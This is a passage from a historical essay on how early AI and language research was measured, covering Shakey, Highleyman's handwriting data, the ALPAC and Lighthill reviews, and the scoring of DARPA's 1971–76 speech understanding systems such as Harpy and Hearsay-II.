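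#### What the robot had to do

Typical commands for the first complete system, in 1969, were to go to a given position or to push three objects together. In the best-known test, the robot had to push a box off a platform it could not climb. It found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the box off. A passage in SRI's *Proposal for Research on Automatic Program Synthesis Systems* calls for experiments of this kind, in which the automaton discovers an obvious intermediate goal for itself, and for missions in which someone changes the surroundings along the way. The passage gives no success rate for any of them.

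The 1969 system's control program turned a plan into a series of movements and never checked whether each had worked. Raphael admitted that a long plan therefore had "virtually no chance" of succeeding, even when it was correct. By the end of 1971 the team had replaced almost everything except the vehicle, and the new control program checked the result of each step before choosing the next.

The experimenters tested the new version with two tasks in a set of six rooms and a hallway. In the first, they typed an instruction to block a certain door with a certain box. The planner worked out a route through a room whose contents the robot's model listed as unknown, and the experimenters put another box there, in front of the exit. The robot photographed this obstacle, calculated its size and position, added it to the model and took another route. It could do this without making a new plan because,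 as Fikes, Hart and Nilsson explain in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, the planner had replaced the particular rooms and doors in its plan with blanks that other rooms and doors could fill. The second task was to clear the door that the obstacle had blocked, and the planner reused part of the first plan.

This was a real advance on 1969, and the team tested the abilities it had set out to build, reusing plans and recovering from errors. But the surprise occurred in the only room where the model allowed for one. The team also described the two tasks and their expected results in a project report before carrying them out, and the description gives no time limit or number of trials.

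The figures reported for Shakey mostly concern size. The robot's model of the rooms held 170 axioms, which the team considered large by the standards of earlier problem-solving programs. The main computer's memory grew from 64,000 words to about 200,000 longer words. The vehicle had something like a specification. It had to be narrower than a doorway, weigh about 200 pounds and climb slopes of up to ten per cent. There was no similar specification for the robot's behaviour. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *Robot* that it could carry out a plan "on a very good day", over a period of hours. But a reporter for *Life* in 1970 described one quick, faultless performance and passed on the researchers' view that such a machine, suitably equipped, could explore the moon for months.

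#### The distance from reconnaissance

Besides being slow and run in a tidy environment, these tests differed from the military purpose in the tasks they allowed. The planner accepted a task only as a description of how the world should be at the end, such as a certain box blocking a certain door. Raphael's example of a task that did not fit was "go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway". This simple patrol has no natural end state, and it needs a plan that repeats a step, which the planner could not construct. In 1972, two years into the decade for which SRI had forecast reconnaissance automata, Raphael told an audience in Tokyo that the team had so far worked only in surroundings where nothing but the robot moved. He now proposed factory inspection and materials handling as the application.

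SRI changed the use it promised from general tasks to reconnaissance and then to factories, but its tests were still problems of moving around and pushing boxes. If the promises had determined what SRI measured, the tests should have changed too.

### Highleyman's characters

Researchers who built machines to read handwriting developed a different kind of measure in the same years. In the late 1950s several American laboratories had published methods, but the inventors of each had tested it only on their own samples, so nobody could say which was best. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), two researchers at Bell Laboratories, Highleyman and Kamentsky, tried to settle the question. They built a scanner that recorded handwritten characters on punched cards, and fifty people each wrote the 26 letters and ten digits, giving 1,800 characters.

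Highleyman and Kamentsky then ran other people's methods on their own cards. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their program recognised 78.4 per cent of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method, it recognised 19.6 per cent of the characters in their data. That was better than random guessing among 36 characters, which would score a little under 3 per cent, but only a quarter of the published figure.

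The lower figure was not the method's true accuracy either, because fifty people is a small sample, and a different scanner or more training examples might have changed the result again. But the comparison showed that the 78.4 per cent depended on the inventors' samples as well as their program, which nobody could have learned from a demonstration by the inventors, however honest.

Bledsoe responded by training his program on the characters of forty writers from the new data and testing it on those of the other ten, probably the first recorded case of a split between training and test data. Other laboratories asked for the cards, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to post them to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. He called them an "unintended, incomplete" and temporary standard, and thought a proper one should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine".

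The work at Bell, a telephone company's laboratory, began with a disagreement between researchers rather than a promise to a sponsor, and it cost little. A benchmark with separate test data therefore appeared a quarter of a century before DARPA made shared tests a regular part of its programmes.

### Free from measurement, or rewarded for firsts?

Evidence from the 1960s laboratories can support two opposite conclusions about their funder. One is that ARPA's loose funding let researchers test whatever interested them, without having to measure anything for the agency. The order of events favours this view, since programs that proved theorems and played games came before IPTO, and SRI's plan for a small vehicle that would learn its tasks came before the Air Force's request.

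The other is that a sponsor who asks for no figures still has to decide whom to pay, and will tend to pay those who have just done something new. If so, funding with few demands also encourages a measure, which is being the first to demonstrate something. A first demonstration needs to work only once, so a laboratory gains little by recording failures or repeating a rival's experiment. Shakey's history fits this well. Nilsson's 1964 plan made the demonstration "a major focus and source of direction" for the research, and the team filmed its main tests. DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* still calls Shakey the first mobile robot with enough AI to find its own way through a set of rooms.

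Electronics (1967) reported that Minsky at MIT, Rosen and Nilsson at SRI, and McCarthy at Stanford were all building robots or robot-like machines. ARPA supported all three groups, so comparing them cannot show whether their similar habits came from the funder or from the field. Each group had its own machine and its own objects, and IPTO did not make them attempt a common task.

The best comparison is within SRI, where researchers who knew how to score a program on shared data did so for handwriting but not for the robot. In 1968 John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart published *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*, which compared error rates on the Bell characters. Munson had belonged to the study group behind the 1964 robot proposal, and Duda and Hart wrote the robot project's 1971 report to NASA, *Research and Applications*, with Raphael and others.

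The problems themselves were part of the reason. Laboratories could mail each other data on punched cards, but only SRI had Shakey and the corridor it ran in. That does not explain why the team published no count of successes and failures on its own tasks, which it could have kept in a notebook. A sponsor with any interest in reconnaissance might have asked for such a count.

Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that they were used somewhat in the 1960s, were largely dormant in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s. ARPA's terms became stricter in the 1970s, so neither loose nor strict funding produced shared tests by itself.

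Researchers also judged work by first demonstrations before ARPA did. Newell recalled a flood of letters in 1956 and 1957, many from strangers, congratulating him and Simon on the Logic Theorist, and none of his later work drew a similar response. IPTO adopted the same standard and funded a decade of work judged by it, which left its laboratories with little reason to count how often their programs failed.

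## Reviews in which sponsors checked the promises

IPTO left its laboratories to judge their own work, but the agencies that paid for machine translation, and later Britain's Science Research Council, asked outsiders to judge it. Sponsors who ask outsiders rarely tell them how to measure success, so the reviewers have to decide what the research is for, and that decision can largely determine their verdict. For example, a project that teaches linguists a great deal but produces barely readable English is a success as science but a failure as a translation service.

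### ALPAC asks whether anyone needs the product

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the NSF, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise his agency, the Defense Department and the CIA on machine translation. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two members, David Hays of RAND and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*.

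ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two grounds on which an agency could justify supporting research on automatic language processing. The field might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or the work might offer a clear promise of early savings, better performance or help with an operational need. The committee concluded that the second, practical aim had motivated much of the work, and judged it by that aim.

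ALPAC began with the demand for translation. The CIA had told Congress in 1960 that translators could not keep up with Soviet publishing. ALPAC found that the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that bought translations from specialists working at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. No intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translators, and some witnesses said that analysts had no time to read more. ALPAC was measuring demand by what people wanted to read, rather than by everything the Soviets published, as the CIA had. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation in total. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote. Machine translation could now justify its cost only by being faster, cheaper or better than human translation.

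Machine translations were not faster than human ones. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio ran a system that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, and editors corrected the output. An average document took 109 days and an urgent one 44, mostly because of queues, editing and page production. The Joint Publications Research Service, which used human translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

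To compare costs, ALPAC imagined an agency whose 50 analysts read 11 million Russian words a year.

| Method | Yearly cost | ALPAC's rating of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine output | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |
| JPRS | $240,000 | Fair |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Machine output corrected by editors | $400,000 | Fair |
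| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |

The committee preferred to hire analysts who could read Russian, or teach analysts to read it, and spend nothing on translation. It cited studies in which scientists learned to read Russian texts in their own field in 200 hours or less.

### What a slow reader costs

Uncorrected output looked like a bargain, at $7.63 per thousand Russian words against $21.60 from JPRS. ALPAC tested the bargain by charging for the reader's time:

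saving = human price − machine price − (reader's hourly cost × number of readers × extra hours of reading)

ALPAC valued an analyst's time at $10 an hour. A thousand words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in raw machine output, so the slower reading cost 80 cents per reader. The human translation cost $21.60 and the machine output $7.63, so an agency with one reader saved $13.17 by using the machine output. It still saved 37 cents with 17 readers, but lost 43 cents with 18. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations. If every copy had a reader, machine output cost that agency $126 more per thousand words than human translation (ALPAC printed $127).

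Counting readers' time was a good idea, but the threshold of 17 or 18 readers is much less certain than it looks. The doubled reading time came from ALPAC's own experiment. The committee also quoted a study by the American Institutes for Research in which people read raw output only 21 per cent more slowly, which would raise the threshold to between 65 and 85 readers. The same study found that readers understood 25 to 29 per cent less, a loss the formula leaves out. ALPAC also mixed its units. Prices were per thousand Russian words, which become about 1,350 English words, while reading times were per thousand English words. Correcting only that lowers the threshold to about 13. The number of copies also doesn't show how many people read a translation, and the committee itself suspected that agencies were translating a good deal that nobody read.

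### Editing and rating

ALPAC tested editing by asking 23 translators to translate a passage from a Russian book on cybernetics and correct a computer's version of another passage. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both jobs. The four fastest translators lost 34 per cent of their output when they corrected the machine, and the four slowest gained 37 per cent. Eight people found correcting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and six noticed little difference. In its main text the committee stressed the equal averages and quoted at length a translator who could have worked as quickly from scratch. Hutchins objects that this turned an inconclusive study into a negative one. The same figures could have supported using the machine in offices with slow translators.

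John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran its most careful experiment. He collected six English translations of passages from the cybernetics book, three by people and three by machines, and chose 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated them for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The students knew that machines had translated some of the sentences but not which ones, and none of them saw two versions of the same sentence.

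Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Students read a translated sentence, then a careful translation of the original, and rated how much the second added. If it added a lot, the sentence under test had lost or distorted the meaning. Another 18 people, who read scientific Russian, made the same judgement against the Russian text.

The students' average intelligibility scores were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Fidelity ratings and reading times put the six translations in almost exactly the same order. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so Carroll advised anyone using the method to rate many sentences with at least three or four raters. He tested only one book and one pair of languages, but the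 gap was wide and the raters had no way to favour human or machine translation.

ALPAC was less careful with another comparison. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked five JPRS translations and five from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division. The JPRS translations scored 2,350 points and the Division's scored 1,500. Carroll calculated that a gap of this size could be due to chance, and the Division's lowest-ranked entry was a rough draft by a human translator. ALPAC left both points out of its main text and wrote that the editors judged the JPRS text better than the Air Force's "machine-aided" translations.

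### The case against ALPAC, and for it

ALPAC printed recent output from four systems, in which guinea pigs became "maritime piglets" and some Russian words stayed in Russian. It also printed a dozen sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that these were easier to read. Hutchins calls the comparison invalid, because Dostert's team had built the 1954 system to demonstrate those sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article on space biology that nobody had prepared for them. ALPAC did not mention that two of the four systems were still experimental.

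The committee did understand the limits of the 1954 demonstration. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging" and noted that excellent output from selected text had no practical significance. Its comparison is good evidence that the demonstration had misled people, but a hurried reader could easily misread it as evidence that translation programs had got worse in ten years.

The more serious objection is that ALPAC judged research by the price of its product. A laboratory's first systems are nearly always worse and more expensive than the established method, so an early enough cost comparison would stop most new technology. The committee replied that the sponsors had paid for a product. That was true of the CIA and the Air Force but much less true of the NSF, which had supplied a third of the money and wanted research of scientific merit. Hutchins adds that ALPAC considered only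 Russian-to-English translation for American agencies, and so missed the needs of commerce and of multilingual countries.

Hutchins also disputes the total of nearly $20 million in spending that made the results look so poor. It included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, almost $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that few people counted as machine translation, and Air Force money that probably went largely to equipment. He puts the real figure nearer $12 million or $13 million. He still thinks the committee was right about the quality of the output and the poor return.

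ALPAC advised the agencies to keep funding research on language. It wanted them to support computational linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translators, and to pay for better glossaries, faster production and practical ways of measuring quality. In a test at a German military translation agency, translators without a computer-made glossary had taken 66 per cent longer on average than those with one.

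Some of the committee's colleagues feared that officials would read the report as a reason to cut everything, so Pierce wrote a further statement, which the Academy printed at the front. He asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for linguistics at four or five centres, more than the government's average annual spending on machine translation over the previous decade. He argued that the work had to be large because experiments with "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The best-known of these experiments was Dostert's, which used 250 words.

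Hutchins holds that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. But the decline had begun before the report. The universities of Washington and Michigan had stopped in 1962 and Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The report gave sponsors a reason to finish withdrawing.

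### Lighthill's three categories

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, approached Sir James Lighthill to be its sole reviewer of the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) explains that he agreed to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading its literature. He ran no experiments and later charged the council for 39 days' work.

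Lighthill sorted AI into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to do useful jobs, and he judged it by its practical results. Category C covered computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and he judged it by what psychologists and biologists learned from it. Category B was mostly robot building, which researchers presented as a bridge between the other two, and Lighthill asked whether it really connected them.

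According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill found gains in factory automation and benefits to psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of research on AI for its own sake. He also found failures in category A, advanced automation, where programs that proved theorems had fallen short of hopes. He blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply at every step of a search. If each step offers ten choices, a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead.

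Lighthill thought the best work in category B was SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which conversed in English about a simulated world of toy blocks. He praised it highly, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer" and expected the best further developments to come through category C. His scheme made it very hard for category B to succeed, because he credited useful results to A and results about the mind to C, which left B with work that had not yet produced results.

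### The replies

The council published the report with comments by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues in *Lighthill Report* (1973). Not all the comments were hostile. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted that AI was justified mainly by what it revealed about human thought, but complained that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He argued that writing a program forces psychologists to state a theory precisely enough to test it at once.

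McCarthy rejected Lighthill's three categories altogether. In a 1974 review he wrote that anyone who took them seriously would find that "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". McCarthy saw AI as the study of how problems can be solved, whether or not brains solve them that way or industry has a use for the answer. Lighthill had no category for that aim, so he could not find progress towards it. McCarthy conceded, though, that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease. He was criticizing the habit of rewarding researchers for reporting that a computer had done something for the first time, without explaining the mechanism.

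Donald Michie, who led the largest British AI group at Edinburgh, called Lighthill unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult experts, especially those abroad. Lighthill listed about fifty people whose work he had consulted, including McCarthy, Minsky, Nilsson and Raphael, but he cited no particular papers, so nobody can check what he took from them. Nilsson and ten other Americans protested to Flowers by letter. Another critic cited a Mars vehicle planned at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a practical use for category B. This example met Lighthill's standard, although the vehicle was still only promised.

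### Why the council wanted a report

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's and Michie's papers to trace the origins of the Lighthill report's verdict. He argues that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it seemed. He also shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar suspects that the report's three categories came from Michie, who in the mid-1960s had drawn the field for the council as a dumbbell, with computer science and automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them.

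The computing historian Thomas Haigh goes further. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. In a 1982 letter to the council's chairman, Lighthill boasted that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines". This fits Haigh's reading, but Lighthill was defending a ten-year-old report, so the letter is weak evidence of what Flowers intended in 1971.

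Agar's two findings are also slightly in tension, because Lighthill, given his convictions, would probably have judged robot research harshly without any steer. The council could have influenced the measure just by choosing him, much as a sponsor who wanted a more favorable verdict could have chosen Longuet-Higgins.

Lighthill did not apply his practical standard evenly either. Michie liked large projects with industrial uses and had helped to launch a company that sold software from his department. Agar asks whether Lighthill was unaware of this or set it aside. Within the university, colleagues with heavy teaching loads also resented the department's publicity and its emphasis on research.

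### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM disputes the usual account, in which Lighthill's report destroyed British support for AI, other governments began to ask harder questions, and the field endured a "winter" from 1974 to 1980. It cites the growth of SIGART, the AI group of the main American society for computing, from 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period usually remembered as a golden age.

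These figures rule out a general collapse of interest, but they do not measure funding. A student could join SIGART for a small fee even if a nearby laboratory had lost a contract, and Haigh gives no yearly totals for AI funding. He concedes that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. Their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people could easily have come to see those laboratories' bad years as bad years for the whole field.

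The usual account is also weak on causes. American support for military research changed in the early 1970s because of Congress and the war in Vietnam, and the Lighthill report isn't needed to explain it. There is better evidence that the report did damage in Britain, at least at Edinburgh. In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that Lighthill's picture of a flourishing department was too rosy. Haigh's next column uses the word "winter" only for the two-decade slump after the boom of the 1980s. The evidence supports a narrower claim about the 1970s, that some leading laboratories had trouble with their sponsors while the number of people interested in AI kept rising.

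### What researchers measured afterwards

According to Hutchins, Carroll's ratings for ALPAC greatly influenced later evaluations of machine translation. His scales could in principle be used to measure how close a new system came to a human translator, but for some years few American projects were left to rate. ARPA returned to the subject in the early 1990s, and Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) describes plans to test prototypes from IBM, Dragon Systems and a team of three universities on financial texts. By then ARPA was testing its other language programmes in a similar way, so little of the credit for these plans belongs to ALPAC.

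Lighthill relied on expert judgement and proposed no test that a robot could pass or fail. There is no evidence that British robot builders began to count their failures because of him. Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer also relied on expert judgement when they assessed the field in 1982.

Lighthill also cannot have prompted the stricter measures that American sponsors introduced at about the same time, because ARPA's plan for speech understanding dates from 1971, the year Flowers first wrote to him. Pierce could have influenced the measures, since he had extended his scepticism to speech recognition in a letter published in 1969.

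## The speech understanding programme and its written targets

Pierce's letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", appeared in October 1969 in the journal of the Acoustical Society of America. *The DARPA SUR Program*, a chapter of KubeDojo's online history, quotes its harsher lines. Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with the appeal of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He wrote that most people who built speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and he expected their machines to stay very limited until the machines could understand speech about as easily as a native speaker does.

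ARPA nevertheless started a five-year, $15 million speech research programme in 1971. Before it began, the researchers wrote down what the machines would have to do, mostly as numerical targets. Dostert, Rosenblatt and the Shakey team had never worked to such a list. Wayne Lea, a speech scientist who held one of the contracts and later helped to review the programme, recalled that Pierce's letter had put the field on the defensive. Researchers accused of being mad inventors had a good reason to offer something a sceptic could check, though Lea does not say in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that the list was a reply to Pierce.

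### From ten thousand words to one thousand

Lawrence Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, believed that people would work with computers much faster if they could talk to them. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records Bill Woods, of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), recalling four years later that ARPA had brought together experts in computing, linguistics, phonetics and speech engineering and given them an enormous list of requirements to meet in three years. After a couple of days of discussion, they answered, "No, we can't do that at all", but said they had a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives.

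Their report, dated May 1971 and written under Allen Newell's chairmanship, contained the same bargain.

| | What ARPA first asked for | What the group offered |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words, slightly selected |
| Speakers | Any number | Many cooperative speakers of General American English |
| Sound | Noisy, over a telephone | A quiet room and a good microphone |
| Speed | Real time | A few times real time, on a machine that ran 100 million instructions a second |
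| Deadline | 1973 | 1976 |

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reprints the rest of the list. The system had to accept connected speech, meaning sentences spoken without pauses between words. Its builders could tune it slightly to each speaker, and users should have to adapt only in ways that came naturally to them. It could have "a highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task. It had to interact gracefully and make semantic errors in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. The group gave this "a moderate chance of success".

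Nine people signed the report that set the test, and six of them worked at organisations that would compete for the money. Newell and Raj Reddy were at Carnegie-Mellon University (CMU), as Newell's university was by then called, Woods at BBN, James Forgie at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Jeffrey Barnett at the System Development Corporation (SDC) and John Munson at SRI. ARPA went on to pay all five organisations to build systems. The other three signatories were Licklider, Cordell Green and Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT who later published a well-known review of the programme's results.

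That arrangement gave them a reason to make the test easy, though not so easy that ARPA would lose interest. The figures they chose were demanding, since three of the four completed systems missed the error target. They had freedom in the targets without figures, where they did not specify how many speakers counted as "many", how much tuning was slight, or how artificial an artificial syntax could be.

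They also saw that targets alone would not make the systems comparable. Their report asked for public recordings of known structure and warned that without them "it will never be possible to understand the claims or their basis". ARPA followed this advice only in part. Lea's later employer, the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, analysed a common set of 31 test sentences for the contractors and studied whether they could all attempt the same task, but each organisation chose its own.

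### What counted as an error

As its name implied, the programme put understanding a sentence ahead of recognising every word when it scored systems. The systems answered questions from a database by turning each spoken sentence into a query. Erman and colleagues counted a sentence as semantically correct if its query was identical to the one that a perfect transcript would have produced. By the end of 1976 their system, Hearsay-II, got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of its test sentences but produced the wrong query for only 9 per cent, so scoring by meaning roughly halved its error rate. The score suited a machine meant to act on requests, because mishearing "a" as "the" usually does not change what is being requested.

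Woods described experiments from early in the programme that supported this choice. People trained to read spectrograms, which are charts of the energy in speech at each frequency over time, tried to identify sounds from a small stretch of the chart. They got about a quarter of them wrong, even though they could name several candidates for each. In another experiment, they used a computer to find the vocabulary words that fitted a partial description, then chose the ones that made sense together. They identified 96 per cent of the words, and nearly all their remaining mistakes confused "a" with "the". Woods concluded that the sound does not contain enough information to identify the words, and that knowledge of grammar and subject matter can supply the rest.

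SRI's first year shows how much a program might supply beyond what it recognised in the sound. The team used the simulated world of toy blocks from Winograd's SHRDLU. *Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, 1973) prints the record of a demonstration in which the program processed a recording of "Put the black block in the box". The program could not yet recognise "put", "the" or "in", so the experimenters typed those words and left it to find the other three in the sound. At "black" it had to choose among five colours, and at "block" among four nouns. For the last word it first picked "black" again, with low confidence, then rejected this because the sentence could not end there, and settled on "box". Donald Walker, who led the project, was more open than most people who had staged demonstrations in the 1950s. He stated which words the team had typed and that they had tested the word-recognising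 routines on only two speakers.

IBM's researchers, who worked on connected speech in the same years without ARPA's money, offer a rough comparison. According to Erman and colleagues, IBM's stated goals left little room for the strong limits on grammar and task that the ARPA groups exploited. IBM called its work speech recognition and aimed to identify the words spoken. Without the 1971 list, ARPA's contractors probably would not all have scored themselves by meaning, on a narrow task with an artificial grammar.

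### The results of September 1976

CMU finished with two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II, and BBN had HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"). SDC and SRI had worked together since the middle of the programme, with SDC responsible for the acoustics and SRI for grammar, meaning and dialogue. Walker explains in *Research on Speech Understanding and Related Areas at SRI* that the joint system never had a full test because SDC lost its computer facility. The results under SDC's name come from a system of its own.

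Harpy was ready for its final task on 13 August 1976, and CMU demonstrated it on 8 September. Erman and colleagues reproduce Lea's comparison of the four systems, which gives computing in millions of instructions per second of speech. The 1971 target works out at about 300 in that unit. The branching factor is the average number of words that a system's grammar allows at each point in a sentence.

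| | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding documents | Finding documents | Planning travel | Retrieving data |
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words | 1,097 words | 1,000 words |
| Branching factor | 33 | 33 and 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Speakers | 3 men, 2 women | 1 man | 3 men | 1 man |
| Training sentences per speaker | 20 | 20 | None | None |
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
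| Semantic error | 5% | 9% and 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Computing used | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the specification. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Harpy got 3 per cent of words wrong. He called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction being "realized on time and within budget".

Hearsay-II probably missed the error target, even on the simpler of its two grammars. Its reported error rate of 9 per cent on that grammar would have met the target, but the test had only 22 sentences, of which the system misunderstood two. A system that misunderstood one sentence in five would still make two mistakes or fewer in 22 sentences about 15 per cent of the time. Reddy reports 16 per cent for the same grammar on about 100 sentences, and those came from the data CMU had used to develop the system, which would normally lower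 the measured error rate. Erman and colleagues wrote only that Hearsay-II came close to the goals.

The speed target was generous because the study group had assumed a computer that ran 100 million instructions a second, while CMU's ran about 350,000. Harpy easily met the target by Reddy's count of instructions, but it took 80 seconds to process one second of speech on CMU's computer. A user would have waited three and a half minutes for an answer to a typical 2.6-second test sentence, at an estimated cost of five dollars.

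Harpy met the vaguer targets if they are read generously. The targets called for "many" speakers, and Harpy had five. They also allowed "slight" tuning, which meant that each speaker first recorded 20 to 30 sentences. KubeDojo notes that later accounts differ on whether that was slight or substantial. The comparison omits graceful interaction, the one target that nobody could express as a number.

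### A thousand words, and how many choices?

All four systems had about 1,000 words, as the specification required, but vocabulary size is a poor guide to how hard the speech is to recognise. Erman and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar of seven words: *please*, *help*, *show*, *me*, *us*, *everything* and *something*. Every sentence starts with "please help" or "please show", followed by "me" or "us", and the "show" sentences end with "everything" or "something". That allows six sentences. A program that knows the grammar never has to choose among all seven words, only between "help" and "show", "me" and "us", and perhaps "everything" and "something", and the words in each pair sound quite different.

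The size of a choice can be stated in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among N equally likely words takes log₂ N bits:

- any of 1,011 words: log₂ 1,011 ≈ 10.0 bits
- a branching factor of 33 (Harpy): log₂ 33 ≈ 5.0 bits
- a branching factor of 105 (SDC): log₂ 105 ≈ 6.7 bits
- a branching factor of 196 (HWIM): log₂ 196 ≈ 7.6 bits

Harpy's grammar therefore provided about half the information needed to identify each word before the program had examined any sound. HWIM's grammar provided about a quarter, and the difference in the number of possible sentences grows with every word. The test sentences for CMU's document task averaged seven words. With Harpy's 33 choices at each point, there are about 43 billion possible seven-word sentences. With HWIM's 196, there are about 11 million billion, or some 260,000 times as many.

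The specification called for a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, so a contractor could meet the vocabulary target and still choose how hard the task would be. Hearsay-II's error rate depended heavily on that choice. With the program and vocabulary unchanged, it rose from 9 to 26 per cent when the branching factor went from 33 to 46, an increase of only half a bit per word.

HWIM's harder task is not enough to show that it was as good as Harpy. SDC's system had a much smaller branching factor and one speaker instead of three, yet it did worse than HWIM. HWIM and SDC also had no training sentences from their speakers, which made their tasks harder in a way the branching factor doesn't measure. The branching factor is itself unreliable. Lea's comparison gives 33 for Hearsay-II, while Erman and colleagues give its main task 10 when they average over the whole grammar and 40 when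 they average over the sentences actually spoken, with as many as 292 choices at one point.

Averages of this kind can mislead because a few points with very many choices raise them a great deal. Suppose a seven-word sentence has six points with four choices each and one point, perhaps an author's name, with 205. The average is about 33 choices, which would mean five bits a word if every point had that many. But the six easy points take two bits each and the hard one takes 7.7, so the average is 2.8 bits a word. In one experiment Hearsay-II misunderstood 4 of 34 sentences with the full 1,011 words, and 7 of 34 with only 250 words and a looser grammar, even though the larger vocabulary offered more choices on average. Erman and colleagues thought the larger language might be easier because most of its choices fell in a few places.

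Erman and colleagues wrote that nobody had an agreed way to adjust for task difficulty, and Lea complained in 1977 that almost no one was working on measures of it. In 1983 IBM's group proposed a measure called perplexity, which is based on the average number of bits per word instead of the average number of possible next words. The group remarked that vocabulary size, the most prominent figure on the 1971 list of targets, was "practically useless" by itself as a guide to difficulty.

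CMU tested Harpy and Hearsay-II on the same task and the same sentences, but BBN and SDC did not share that common test. The five-year programme ended with no way to tell whether BBN's HWIM, which got 44 per cent of sentences right, was better or worse engineered than Harpy, which got 95 per cent. KubeDojo says that the programme required its contractors to settle their disagreements on the same task, and judges that this method worked, but that is true only of the two CMU systems.

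### Why Harpy suited the targets

Harpy came out of a study of two earlier CMU programs. Hearsay-I, from 1972, kept its knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning in separate modules. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, put everything into one network and searched every path through it. Over a range of tasks, Hearsay-I got 69 per cent of sentences wrong and Dragon 51 per cent, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower. In his doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre tried to find out which of the two programs' design choices mattered. He kept Dragon's single network, dropped the probabilities attached to its links, and searched only the most promising paths.

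A compiling program built the network before anyone spoke. With the tiny grammar above, it would work as follows:

1. It turns the grammar into a map of words. "Please" leads to "help" and "show", and so on, until every one of the six sentences is a path from the start to the end.
2. It replaces each word with a small map of all the ways people pronounce it.
3. It applies rules for what happens where words meet, such as the last sound of "please" blending into the first sound of "show".

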